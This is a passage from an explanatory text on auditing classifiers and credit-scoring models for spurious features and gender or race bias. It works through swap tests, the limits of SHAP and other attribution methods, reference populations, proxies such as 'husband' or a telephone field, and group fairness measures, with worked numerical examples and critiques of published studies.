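Testing in only one direction could therefore miss the shortcut. Even the last row doesn't show that the classifier ignores snow. The probability of "husky" might fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing the label, so the auditor should record the probabilities too. The number of photographs also matters, because if none of 100 labels change, the true rate of label changes could still be about 3%.

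The auditor needs a control because cutting and pasting may itself change the classifier's prediction. The auditor can use the same software to paste each husky onto a different photograph of grass. Suppose that 64 of the 100 huskies are classified as "wolf" on snow and 6 on the new grass. Snow then accounts for a difference of 58 percentage points. Pasting the huskies onto pale sand would help show whether the classifier responds to snow specifically or to any light background, as the classifier built by Ribeiro and colleagues did.

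In 2026, Achara and colleagues reported results for a similar manipulation with birds. They used a version of Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the skewed training set, 98% of the birds had the matching background. The test set had 250 images for each of the four combinations of bird and background. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst combinations, averaged over several training runs.

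| Network | Skewed training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| ResNet | 0.24 | 0.03 |

A gap of 0.42 corresponds to about 105 of the 250 images in a group. The networks with balanced training were tested on the same images, so difficult backgrounds or clumsy pasting probably didn't cause most of the gap. But the study compared groups of images instead of moving each bird from one background to the other, so it doesn't show how many individual predictions the background would change.

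### How an edit can mislead

Editing an image nearly always changes more than the suspected feature. A husky cut from a lawn may keep a green fringe or a shadow that falls the wrong way, and adding a large patch of snow makes the whole picture brighter. An inserted logo can cover part of a truck, which may explain some of the drop that Kauffmann and colleagues measured. A feature that overlaps the animal, such as snow on a wolf's fur, may be impossible to remove without changing the animal too.

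The way editing software saves a picture can also affect the result. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple program that looks for factory defects by comparing each product photograph with photographs of defect-free products. When they switched to a better method of resizing the images, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, because the program had relied on pixel-level detail that the new method smoothed away. An auditor should therefore pass the unedited photographs through the same software as the edited ones, so that resizing and compression affect both equally.

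Covering a region is easier than replacing it, but the result is harder to interpret. Achara and colleagues (2026) covered an eighth of each image. Covering the regions linked to the task usually lowered accuracy more than covering random regions did. Covering the regions linked to the shortcut had a weaker effect, and sometimes widened the accuracy gap between groups. The team don't consider these results conclusive, because a network trained on whole images may behave strangely when part of an image is blank.

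### Why a map can't replace the test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some popular methods, an attribution score alone can't guarantee an answer to the question behind the swap test. Their theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

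The theorem also requires that the baseline include values of the feature outside the range of changes the auditor cares about, and that the set of possible models include functions made of straight-line pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

Suppose a model f has one input, the brightness of the snow, which ranges from 0 to 1 with a baseline of 0. By completeness, the score for a photograph with brightness 0.8 is f(0.8) − f(0). If the model's output rises from 0.1 at brightness 0 to 0.9 at brightness 0.5 and then stays there, the score is 0.8, even though making the snow slightly lighter or darker has no effect. A second model, whose output stays at 0.1 up to brightness 0.8 and then climbs steeply, gets a score of 0, although slightly brighter snow would change its output a great deal.

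Bilodeau and colleagues show that this happens in general. For any score, there is a model that produces it and ignores small changes to the feature, and another that produces it and responds to them. Now take any rule that uses only the scores to decide whether a model is sensitive to the feature. Let Sens be the lowest probability, over all sensitive models, that the rule flags the model, and Spec the lowest probability, over all insensitive ones, that it clears the model. Then

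Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no such rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

This is a statement about the worst case over all models in the set. It doesn't show that scores are uninformative about the networks people actually train. In the husky study by Colin and colleagues, some maps helped people predict a network's labels, which suggests that scores can be informative. The statement doesn't apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly, or to plain gradients and LIME, which are not complete in the required sense. It also doesn't make the scores wrong about the comparison with the baseline. In the example, the first model does give a much higher output for this snow than for none, as its score of 0.8 indicates.

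The team also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, by at most a tenth of its range, so a method that failed them could still find a large patch of snow in the wolf example.

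The theorem doesn't apply to repeatedly querying the model, because this tests the model's behaviour directly, but it can take many queries. For ten pixels and a model whose output changes only gradually, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect sensitivity to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A swap test needs far fewer because the auditor tries only the change they care about, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to other changes.

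### Repairing the model

The simplest fix is to collect pictures that break the link between animal and background, such as huskies on snow and wolves on grass, and retrain. Balanced training closed most of the gap for birds, as the table above shows. It helped less with a ResNet for detecting tumours in tissue samples, where the spurious feature was the hospital and the gap fell only from 0.40 to 0.28.

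Developers may have very few pictures of the rare kind, such as huskies on snow. Deep Feature Reweighting, one of the repairs that Delzer and Bender tested, retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of pictures from each combination of label and background. If there are only five huskies on snow, it can use only five pictures from each of the four combinations, or 20 in total. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) can work without any pictures of huskies on snow. It slightly alters a husky photograph so that the classifier labels it "wolf". If the change only added snow, a person labels the altered picture "husky", and CFKD adds it to the training data.

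Masking the background removes the snow from the training images. The developer must then also mask the background when the classifier is in use, or it will receive a kind of image it wasn't trained on. Masks can also leak the shortcut. A wolf standing in deep snow has no visible paws, so even a perfect cut-out contains information about the ground.

Another option is to add a penalty on attributions to the training objective:

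total loss = classification loss + λ × (sum of squared attribution scores in the background)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty on background attributions, and a large λ may reduce accuracy. The developer also has to mark the background in the training pictures. A low penalty doesn't prove that the classifier has stopped using snow. If the attributions are gradients, saturation can bring them close to zero while the classifier still relies on snow.

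Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods on small, heavily skewed image datasets. Methods that used explanations generally performed better than the others, and CFKD was the most consistent. Bender helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful. Delzer and Bender also found that many repair methods depend on labels that mark which images contain the shortcut, and that the validation data had too few of the rare images for a reliable choice between repaired models.

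OSCAR's developers also tried to repair networks without retraining them. They used its maps to weaken a network's features in regions linked to gender and strengthen features in regions linked to hair colour. For one face network, accuracy on the group it classified worst rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they scrambled the positions in the map, that accuracy averaged 21.1%, so the location of the regions mattered. A second face network improved less, from 17.2% to 38.0%. For chest X-rays, one network improved slightly and the other got slightly worse. To tune the method, the team also needed balanced, labelled images, which many developers lack.

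To check a repair, the developer should repeat the swap test on animals and backgrounds not used in the repair. If the training data included pasted snow, the test set should include some unedited photographs of huskies on snow, because the classifier may have learned to recognise the pasting. The developer should report accuracy for each combination of animal and background. Overall accuracy on the old held-out data may fall, as it did when Ribeiro and colleagues cleaned their newsgroup classifier, but that alone doesn't mean the repair failed.

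A repair also doesn't have to erase every trace of the feature from the network. In the OSCAR experiments, a simple classifier could predict gender almost perfectly from the internal features of the hair-colour network, whether training had been skewed (0.982, where 0.5 is guessing) or balanced (0.972), yet the balanced network was far more accurate on the worst-served group. The developer should run the search again after a repair, because a classifier that can no longer use snow may start using the next easiest cue, such as a collar that only the huskies wear.

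## How to measure a loan model's use of gender

If a loan application records gender, it does so in a single field, so an auditor can change "female" to "male", leave the rest of the form alone and see whether the score changes. Researchers who study credit models often use Shapley values to estimate how much gender contributed to one applicant's score. The result depends on the model, but also on whom the auditor compares the applicant with and how the calculation leaves a feature out.

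### What SHAP estimates

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a loan model, the features are the players and the score is the winnings. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the Shapley value of feature i as

φ_i = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

M is the number of features, R is one of the M! orders in which they can arrive, and S_R is the set of features that arrive before feature i in R. The value function v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known.

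If an application's fields are revealed one at a time, the best guess at its score starts at the average over all applicants and changes with each field. Gender's contribution is the change when the gender field is revealed. That change can depend on which fields were revealed earlier, so the formula averages it over every possible order.

The features' Shapley values add up to the difference between the average score and the applicant's score. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) lists this as one of four properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The other three are that a feature that never changes the result gets zero, two features that always contribute equally get equal values, and a feature's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each game.

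Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for every subset of the features, and a form with 30 fields has over a billion subsets. SHAP methods therefore estimate the values or use shortcuts. The simplest method adds the features in random orders and averages the change in v as each one is added. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs, as LIME does, but chooses weights that make the coefficients Shapley values. Merrick and Taly criticize the popular methods for using finite samples without giving confidence intervals. Without one, an auditor can't tell whether a gender score of −2 points differs from zero only because of sampling error.

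The four properties determine a unique Shapley value for a given game, but they don't determine which game to use. A loan model can't return a score for "income only", because it needs an entry in every field. Whoever computes the Shapley values has to decide what goes into the other fields, and different decisions give different values for the same applicant and model.

### Compared with whom?

Take an invented scorecard that adds points for income and savings and takes 30 points from women. Suppose the auditor fills each missing field from a reference population, ignoring what the open fields contain. For a scorecard like this one, which is a weighted sum of its features, the Shapley value is then

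φ_i = β_i (x_i − μ_i)

where β_i is the feature's weight, x_i is the applicant's value and μ_i is the average in the reference population. Code women as 1 and men as 0. Gender has a weight of −30, and μ is the share of women in the reference. If half are women, a woman's gender attribution is −30 × (1 − 0.5) = −15 and a man's is −30 × (0 − 0.5) = +15.

| Reference population | A woman's gender attribution | A man's gender attribution |
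|---|---|---|
| Half women | −15 | +15 |
| One-tenth women | −27 | +3 |
| Men only | −30 | 0 |
| Women only | 0 | +30 |

The scorecard is the same in every row. When only a tenth of the reference population are women, the average is close to what a man would get, so a woman falls far below it and a man is barely above it. The −30 in the third row is the number of points a woman loses by not being a man, which is probably what most people would want to know. The 0 in the last row is just as correct, but it compares women only with other women. A lender could use it to report truthfully that no female applicant lost points because of her gender, without mentioning the comparison.

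In an additive scorecard like this one, a man's attribution for gender is 30 points higher than a woman's whatever the reference, so the auditor can report that difference. Otherwise, the attribution means little without a description of the reference.

The way software codes gender can accidentally determine the reference applicant's gender. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists an input of all zeros as a common reference, along with the population average and samples from the training data. If women are coded as 1, the all-zeros applicant is a man. If a developer swaps the codes, the all-zeros applicant becomes a woman, and every woman's gender attribution changes from −30 to 0. An average reference has a different problem because it describes an applicant who is half female. A weighted sum can use that value, but a decision tree has to send the applicant down either the male or the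 female branch.

Merrick and Taly show that gender can receive a small attribution even when a model uses nothing else. In their example, a moving company's model recommends every man and no woman, and 90% of the applicants are men. If a recommendation counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, a recommended man's gender attribution is only 0.10 compared with the applicant pool, because the model recommends 90% of the pool. By the same arithmetic, a rejected woman's is −0.90. An auditor who looked only at men could conclude that gender hardly matters.

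They also consider a model that recommends only men who are good at lifting. The model treats the two conditions identically, but for a man who is a good lifter, KernelSHAP gives 0.05 to gender and 0.45 to lifting, because men are more common than good lifters among applicants. If the reference instead includes every combination of gender and lifting ability equally often, each feature gets 0.375. That looks fairer, but with more features, most of the combinations would describe people who never apply, and their scores could obscure the comparison that matters.

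The measured effect of gender also depends on whether the output is expressed as log odds, a probability or a decision. Many credit models add up log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and convert the total into a probability p. Suppose a model subtracts 1 from every woman's log odds of approval. This lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.27, and one of 0.95 to 0.87. If the lender approves everyone above 0.60, the deduction changes neither decision. Chen and colleagues report a loan experiment in log odds, whereas *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) computes attributions from probabilities, so the sizes of their numbers aren't comparable.

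### Two ways to leave a feature out

So far, the missing fields have come from random members of the reference population, regardless of what is already known about the applicant. Researchers call this interventional removal:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′)]

Here x_S stands for the applicant's own entries in the open fields, and X′ for a random person's entries in the others. Conditional removal fills the missing fields only with entries from people who match the applicant in the open ones:

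v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The distinction matters when features are correlated, as they usually are on a loan application. For example, suppose a second scorecard gives gender no weight but deducts 30 points for a career gap. Half of the applicants are women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men have a gap. Half of all applicants therefore have one, and the average deduction is 15 points. A woman with a gap loses 30 points, 15 more than average, and the attributions divide those 15 points among her features.

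With interventional removal, opening her gender field doesn't change the expected score, because the career gap entry still comes from a random applicant. Gender therefore gets an attribution of 0. Opening the gap field moves the expected score from −15 to −30, so the gap gets the full −15.

With conditional removal, a field's effect on the expected score depends on the order in which the fields are revealed. If her gender is revealed first, the expected score falls by 9, from −15 to −24, because 80% of women have a gap. If her gender is revealed second, the gap is already known and the score doesn't change. Gender's value is the average of −9 and 0, or −4.5. The gap changes the score by −15 if it is revealed first and by −6 if it is revealed second, so its value is −10.5.

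The table adds the scorecard that deducts for gender, applied to the same woman in the same population.

| What the scorecard uses | Removal | Gender | Career gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap only | Interventional | 0 | −15 |
| Career gap only | Conditional | −4.5 | −10.5 |
| Gender only | Interventional | −15 | 0 |
| Gender only | Conditional | −10.5 | −4.5 |

Interventional values show which field the scorecard uses, while conditional values measure how informative each field is about the score in this population. Knowing that someone is a woman helps predict her result on the career-gap scorecard, even though that scorecard doesn't use gender. But conditional values also blur the difference between a model that penalises women and one that doesn't. If every woman and no man had a career gap, gender and the gap would each get a conditional value of −7.5 for both scorecards, so an auditor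 couldn't use these values to tell the scorecards apart.

Merrick and Taly found the same problem with the model that recommends every man. For a man who lifts well, conditional removal attributes 0.05 to gender and 0.05 to lifting, although the model does not use lifting. They call this misleading from a fairness perspective, since the attributions suggest that the model uses both features equally.

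Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend interventional removal. The original justification for SHAP used conditional values, while parts of the software approximated them with independent draws. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the justification wrong, and that attempts to "improve" SHAP by moving closer to the conditional values made it worse. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), their reasoning is that the inputs to an algorithm are formally distinct from the real-world features they record. For example, changing an applicant's recorded gender to "male" can change her score without changing her career.

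On the other side, Chen and colleagues cite Aas, Frye and their co-authors, who use conditional values. Frye's team objects that independent draws produce impossible cases. On a loan form, for example, a 22-year-old could be given another applicant's 25 years of employment. The training data contains no such people, so the model's scores for them may be meaningless, but those scores still go into the average. Changing gender alone rarely creates an impossible applicant, but gender's Shapley value also averages over orders in which the other fields combine two people's values.

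Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". To illustrate the first case, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the population average. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default far more than the conditional one did. This was close to guaranteed, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model is β_i (x_i − μ_i), the amount the log odds fall when that feature is set to its average. Still, the result shows that the interventional version suits an applicant who wants to know what to change. It doesn't settle which reasons a lender must legally give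 for a refusal.

Their second case is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. The team simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist doesn't care which of two correlated genes a model happened to use, so spreading the credit over both helps.

For disparate treatment, interventional values seem clearly right, because the issue is how the model uses the gender field. If a scorecard has no weight on gender, a conditional value of −4.5 for gender suggests that something else on the form is correlated with it, but isn't evidence of disparate treatment. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear model that predicted mortality among 25,535 people without using their body mass index. The index still got sizeable conditional values because it was correlated with features the model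 did use, such as waist circumference. They propose using conditional values to look for hidden dependence on a sensitive feature that the developer left out, and add that a plain correlation analysis could also find it.

Conditional values are a poor measure of the size of the resulting disparity, though. On the career-gap scorecard, women lose 24 points on average and men lose 6, a difference of 18. Their conditional gender values differ by only 9, because the calculation assigns the other half to the career gap. An auditor who wants to know how groups fare, including after a lender drops gender from the model, should compare the groups' scores directly.

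*Causal Shapley Values* offers a third version, which counts a feature's total effect on the prediction, including effects that run through other features. Suppose that gender affects whether people have career gaps and that gaps don't affect gender. For the woman in the table, the method still assigns −4.5 to gender and −10.5 to the gap on the career-gap scorecard. On the gender scorecard, it now assigns −15 to gender and 0 to the gap, because that scorecard doesn't use the gap and the gap doesn't affect gender. The method can also split gender's total into a direct and an indirect part. However, it requires someone to specify which features cause which, and reasonable people will disagree about that for most of a loan application.

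*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) compares SHAP with a causal estimate on US mortgage records, with race as the protected attribute. SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points of the predicted risk of denial to race. The causal analysis estimated a direct effect of 1.9 points and a further 6.1 points through other features, such as credit scores and debt-to-income ratios. According to the paper, SHAP assigns the indirect effect to those other features, which would explain why its figure for race leaves out the 6.1 points. The reason this figure is also lower than the direct effect is less clear, but part of it may be that SHAP compares an applicant with an average, while the direct effect compares two groups. In the first scorecard, the same difference in reference point turned a deduction of 30 points into an attribution of 15.

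### From one applicant to all of them

Averaging gender's attributions over all applicants doesn't measure how much the model uses gender, because positive and negative attributions cancel. For the scorecard that takes 30 points from women, with equal numbers of women and men, the average is 0.5 × (−15) + 0.5 × 15 = 0. The average attribution is also zero for every feature of a linear model, whatever its weight, if the reference population is the applicants themselves, because the average of x_i − μ_i is then zero.

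Grabowicz and colleagues, like many others, average the absolute values instead, so that positive and negative attributions don't cancel. In the example, this average is 15, but it shrinks when one group is a smaller share of the applicants. If a tenth of the applicants are women, it is 0.1 × 27 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.4. Gender then looks about a third as important, although every woman still loses 30 points. Reporting the average signed attribution separately for women and men avoids the problem here, because the difference between −27 and +3 is still 30.

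Separate averages can still hide a subgroup. Suppose that the scorecard takes 30 points only from women who apply for business loans, which make up a tenth of the applications from each gender, and that half of the applicants are women. The formula that Grabowicz and colleagues give for a model with two features shows what SHAP does with this. For an applicant of gender g and loan type t, it is

φ_gender = ½ E[f(g, t) − f(G′, t) + f(g, T′) − f(G′, T′)]

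where G′ and T′ are the gender and loan type of a random applicant. The first two terms compare genders for this applicant's own type of loan. The last two compare genders for somebody else's.

For a woman who wants a business loan, the first comparison gives −30 − (−15) = −15. The second gives −3 − (−1.5) = −1.5, since few other applicants want a business loan. Her gender attribution is half the sum, or −8.25, even though she would get 30 more points as a man. A woman who wants any other kind of loan has a gender attribution of −0.75, even though her gender makes no difference to her score. Over all applicants, the average absolute attribution is 1.5 points, so an auditor who ranked features by that average would probably find gender near the bottom.

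The auditor can fix this by explaining the business loans separately, with other business applicants as the reference. The attributions are then −15 for women and +15 for men, as they were for the original scorecard. But the auditor has to think of splitting the applications by loan type. Changing the gender field in each application would expose the 30-point deduction without this split, as long as the auditor looked at the individual differences and not just their average.

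Attributions in real data can also differ between subgroups. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) examined data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Race had a positive attribution for the predictions for every Black defendant and a negative one for every White defendant, and the attributions were larger among men than women. A single figure for race would have overstated its role for women and understated it for men.

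Reading a few explanations cannot replace this kind of breakdown. In the business loan example, a random sample of five applicants has a 59% chance of containing no business loans, in which case the auditor would see only tiny gender scores. Zhou and colleagues found that near-zero scores generalise badly in practice. In the sentence with "memorable", the word "for" scored −0.02, which suggests that common function words do not affect the model's output. But when the researchers tested the rule that such words score between −0.05 and 0.05, it held only 64% of the time.

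Their method is to state a tempting conclusion as a precise rule and check it against every explanation in a dataset. They report how many features the rule covers, how often it is right, and how informative its range is compared with the scores that actually occur. For a loan model, an auditor could test the rule that gender's attribution is within one point of zero. In the business loan example, this rule is right for 90% of applicants, but the exceptions are all the business loans.

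### Race in New York mortgage decisions

*Shapley values and fairness*, a study of real mortgage decisions by Giudici and Neelakantan, appears to show such a hidden subgroup, although its evidence is weaker than it looks. The study covers 157,269 applications made in New York in 2017 by Black and White applicants, about 8% of whom were Black. All the applications had met the initial requirements of the government-backed mortgage programmes, and lenders then declined 6% of them.

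The researchers balanced the data by randomly discarding approved loans. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict which applications lenders had declined. They added up each feature's Shapley values over the applications. To look for bias that depended on loan size, they split the data at the median amount and trained new models on each half. The table gives race's share of the total attribution and its rank among the features.

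| Model | All loans | Smaller loans | Larger loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3% (7th of 7) | 1% (5th of 6) | 91% (1st of 6) |
| Logistic regression | 34% (1st of 7) | 13% (2nd of 6) | 43% (1st of 6) |

Giudici and Neelakantan conclude that the random forest looks fair overall but is biased for larger loans. They call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, describe the same result from a 2025 article by Babaei, Giudici and Neelakantan. Giudici co-wrote all three papers, so they aren't independent confirmations.

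The main difficulty is that the 3% and the 91% come from different forests. The 91% describes a forest trained only on larger loans, so it doesn't show how the forest trained on all loans treats larger loans. To find out, the researchers could have averaged the original forest's attributions over the larger loans alone.

The results for gender are another reason for caution. Gender was the second most important feature in the forest trained on all loans, with 25% of the attribution, even though it had almost no correlation with lenders' decisions in the full data (0.00 to two decimal places, p = 0.13). In the forests for smaller and larger loans, its share was 0.3% and 2%. An account that treats race's jump to 91% as a sign of hidden bias should also explain why gender's share fell. Changes this large may come from instability in the forests rather than from the lenders' decisions.

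A share of attribution also doesn't measure the size of an effect. The study describes race as explaining 91% of the declined loans, but the figure is race's share of the total contribution from the forest's features, which could be large or small. Race's correlation with being declined was only 0.04. An estimate of race's effect in percentage points would have been more useful. The models also had no credit scores or debt figures, so race could partly have been a proxy for those, even though every applicant had passed an initial check. Still, the logistic regressions, like the forests, gave race a larger share among larger loans, so the suspicion deserves a proper test.

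### The German Credit data

Many studies of fairness in lending use a much smaller dataset called German Credit. It contains 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, 700 good and 300 bad. We can't learn much about lending today from a model trained on these loans, and the dataset is especially unsuitable for measuring a model's use of gender.

The German Credit dataset has no separate gender field, only one that combines sex with marital status. The code table that circulated with the data for decades lists 310 applicants as women. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping compared the table with older German documentation and found that this category actually combines women who are or have been married with single men. A SHAP value for "female" on these data therefore partly reflects being a single man, and no recoding can separate the two groups.

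Kanubala, Valera and Gupta point out in *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions* that models usually take the amount and duration of a loan as given, like the applicant's age or income, but these terms are part of the lender's decision and can themselves be discriminatory. Suppose a bank offers women shorter loans with higher monthly payments, and its model then gives them lower scores because of the payments. Even with a clean gender field, interventional attributions would correctly assign the drop in score to the loan terms and none of it to gender. To find the discrimination, the auditor would have to examine how the bank sets the terms, treating the amount and duration as the outputs to explain.

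## Loan models without a gender column: proxies and group outcomes

Lenders barred from using gender usually delete it before training. The auditor then has no gender field to change, and gender's interventional attribution is zero for every applicant. Women can still fare worse. On the career-gap scorecard, they score 18 points lower than men on average. Both figures are correct because the attribution measures only the effect of changing the gender input, while the 18-point gap compares the average scores of women and men.

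An auditor can investigate such a model by measuring approvals and errors separately for women and men. The auditor can then train a second model to predict gender from the remaining features, and look for features that matter to both models. Both steps require data on applicants' gender. US lenders generally may not collect it except for mortgages, so auditors often estimate it from first names.

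### Approval and error rates by group

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a lender that refuses everyone with a career gap. As before, 80% of the women and 20% of the men have one. Among both women and men, 90% of applicants without a gap would repay, compared with 80% of those with one.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 20% | 80% |
| Approved, out of those who would repay | 22% | 82% |
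| Approved, out of those who would default | 11% | 67% |
| Repay, out of those approved | 90% | 90% |

In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) define the main measures of group fairness. Here, Ŷ = 1 if the model approves an applicant, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and D is the applicant's gender.

- Statistical parity requires P(Ŷ = 1 | D) to be the same for women and men. This lender fails, because the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.25. US employment guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and researchers often borrow this "four-fifths rule" for lending.
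- Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates among applicants who are alike in certain chosen features. The lender passes if career gaps are one of those features, since it treats everyone with a gap the same.
- Equal odds requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, D) to be the same for women and men, both among people who would repay and among people who would default. Equal opportunity requires this only for people who would repay. The lender fails both.
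- Sufficiency requires people with the same score to repay at the same rate, whatever their gender. The lender passes.

In this example, whether the model looks discriminatory depends on the measure. A lender accused of discrimination could cite the last row of the table, and a refused woman who would have repaid could cite the second. Changing the cut-off can't satisfy them both, because equal odds and sufficiency conflict whenever the groups repay at different rates and the model makes mistakes. Conditional parity can also mislead, because an auditor who conditions on the career gap hides the feature that produces the difference.

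Real lenders also don't know how many of the people they refused would have repaid. An auditor therefore has to either calculate the second and third rows only for past borrowers, whom the lender or its predecessor chose, or estimate the missing outcomes.

### Credit models with and without gender

Hurlin and colleagues trained six kinds of model on the German Credit data, first with gender and then without it. They tested each model against the measures above. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the measure held exactly in the wider population. They called a model unfair if the p-value was below 0.05.

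The models failed most of the tests when gender was included. Without it, most models passed, and their predictive performance was about the same. But the neural network still failed statistical parity (p ≈ 0.01). One decision tree passed, while another, built by the same standard procedure from a slightly different range of settings, failed nearly every test. Their accuracy was similar (81.5% and 79.0%), so a lender could easily deploy the second tree without suspecting a problem.

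The group labeled "women" in this dataset probably includes single men, as Grömping found, so the tests don't compare women with men. Passing a test also doesn't show that the groups fare equally. With 310 people in one group and 690 in the other, approval rates of 70% and 75% would pass, with a p-value of about 0.10.

To find the features responsible for a failure, Hurlin and colleagues gave every applicant the same value for one feature and repeated the test without changing the model. If the model then passed, they counted the feature as a possible cause. They found six such features for the unfair tree, including credit history, savings and whether the applicant had a telephone. The telephone field was only weakly correlated with gender or default, so an auditor who looked for proxies by correlation alone would probably have missed it. Setting it to "none" for everyone raised the p-value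 for statistical parity from 0.02 to 0.52 and hardly affected how well the tree separated good loans from bad.

Deleting a feature and retraining worked less well. The tree still failed statistical parity after the team removed credit history, savings or loan purpose, presumably because the retrained tree relied on other features instead. Some of the repairs that did work might have passed by luck, since the team tried many features and values on the same 1,000 loans it had used for training.

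### Recovering gender from card records

Researchers usually report how well a model predicts gender as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". If the model gives each applicant a score s for how likely they are to be a woman, then

AUC = P(s_woman > s_man) + ½ P(s_woman = s_man)

for a randomly chosen woman and man. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the career gap alone, the chance that the woman has a gap and the man doesn't is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance of a tie is 0.32, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

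Navya and colleagues predicted gender considerably less well from Taiwanese credit card records, with an AUC of up to 0.65. A single yes-or-no question that 65% of women and 35% of men answered "yes" would predict it equally well. The highest AUCs came from versions that included age and marital status, which one would expect to correlate with gender. Among the financial fields, the credit limit and the latest bill contributed most.

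The team also trained twelve versions of a model to predict default, using two algorithms, three ways of balancing the data, and features with or without the demographic fields. These models looked fair by the usual group measures. The ratio of favourable outcomes between the groups was close to 1, and the differences in error rates were close to 0. Navya and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models contain hidden gender bias that such measures can't detect.

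That conclusion doesn't follow from the AUC, which describes the data, not the default model. If a lender added applicants' first names to its files, the AUC would rise towards 1 even if the default model ignored names. The overlap in important features is better evidence, because the credit limit helps predict both gender and default. But a credit limit can contain information about both without the model using it as a proxy for gender.

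Their other argument is that features such as age received different average SHAP values for women and men. They take this to mean that the model applies different logic to the two groups. However, even if a model treats every 30-year-old identically, age will still have a different average SHAP value for each group if one group is younger. With 30,000 records, even a small such difference will be statistically significant.

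The study does show that a lender can't cite the deletion of the gender column as proof of equal outcomes. The near-equal group results are reassuring, though there could still be differences within a subgroup. Hurlin and colleagues found much the same in these records. On 8,575 cardholders not used for training, most of their models passed every test, and only two failed statistical parity. The researchers suggest that gender has little correlation with default in this dataset.

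### "Husband" as a proxy

*FairLay-ML* (Yu, 2023), an undergraduate thesis at Pennsylvania State University, gives a clearer example of attribution exposing a proxy. Yu used LIME to explain models that predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In a logistic regression that treated women and men unequally, gender itself had little influence on the prediction Yu explained. The second most influential feature was "husband", a value of the relationship field, which reveals gender almost perfectly. An auditor who checked only the score for gender would have missed this proxy.

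Yu then retrained the model on data that no longer distinguished husbands from wives. Accuracy stayed at about 80%, while the average odds difference fell from 0.120 to 0.057. This measure averages the gaps between the groups in the two approval rates used to test equal odds. The same change barely reduced the difference for a decision tree in which "husband" was also prominent (0.070 to 0.067), so a high attribution did not reliably predict how much a repair would help.

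The repair may also have had a side effect. Both models still had a gender column. Before retraining, changing it never altered the prediction in random test cases, but afterward it altered about 1% of predictions. Yu suspects that the random test cases were unrepresentative, but the models may instead have started using gender once "husband" and "wife" were gone. LIME gave a clear explanation for only four of the 24 unfair models in the thesis, so this example shows what the method can find but not how often it will.

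### When leaving out gender hurts women

Removing gender from the data can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose that 90% of women and 80% of men with otherwise identical applications would repay, and that four-fifths of past borrowers were men. A model without gender predicts the average repayment rate for everyone, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82%. If the lender requires 85%, it rejects all of them, including the women, whom it would have approved at 90% if the model had used gender.

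Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used a public dataset from a global online lender to simulate the effects of different laws. The data covered more than 300,000 borrowers, according to *AI Bias*, a summary from the Smith School of Business at two of the researchers' university. The team compared three kinds of rule. The United States bans lenders from collecting or using gender for non-mortgage loans, the European Union lets them collect it but not use it for individual decisions, and Singapore allows both.

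Banning gender as an input substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profits. In one simulation, including gender in the models cut women's rejection rate by 30 to 50 percent (for example, from 20% to between 10% and 14%) and left men's unchanged. Machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical models, predicted better and were more profitable.

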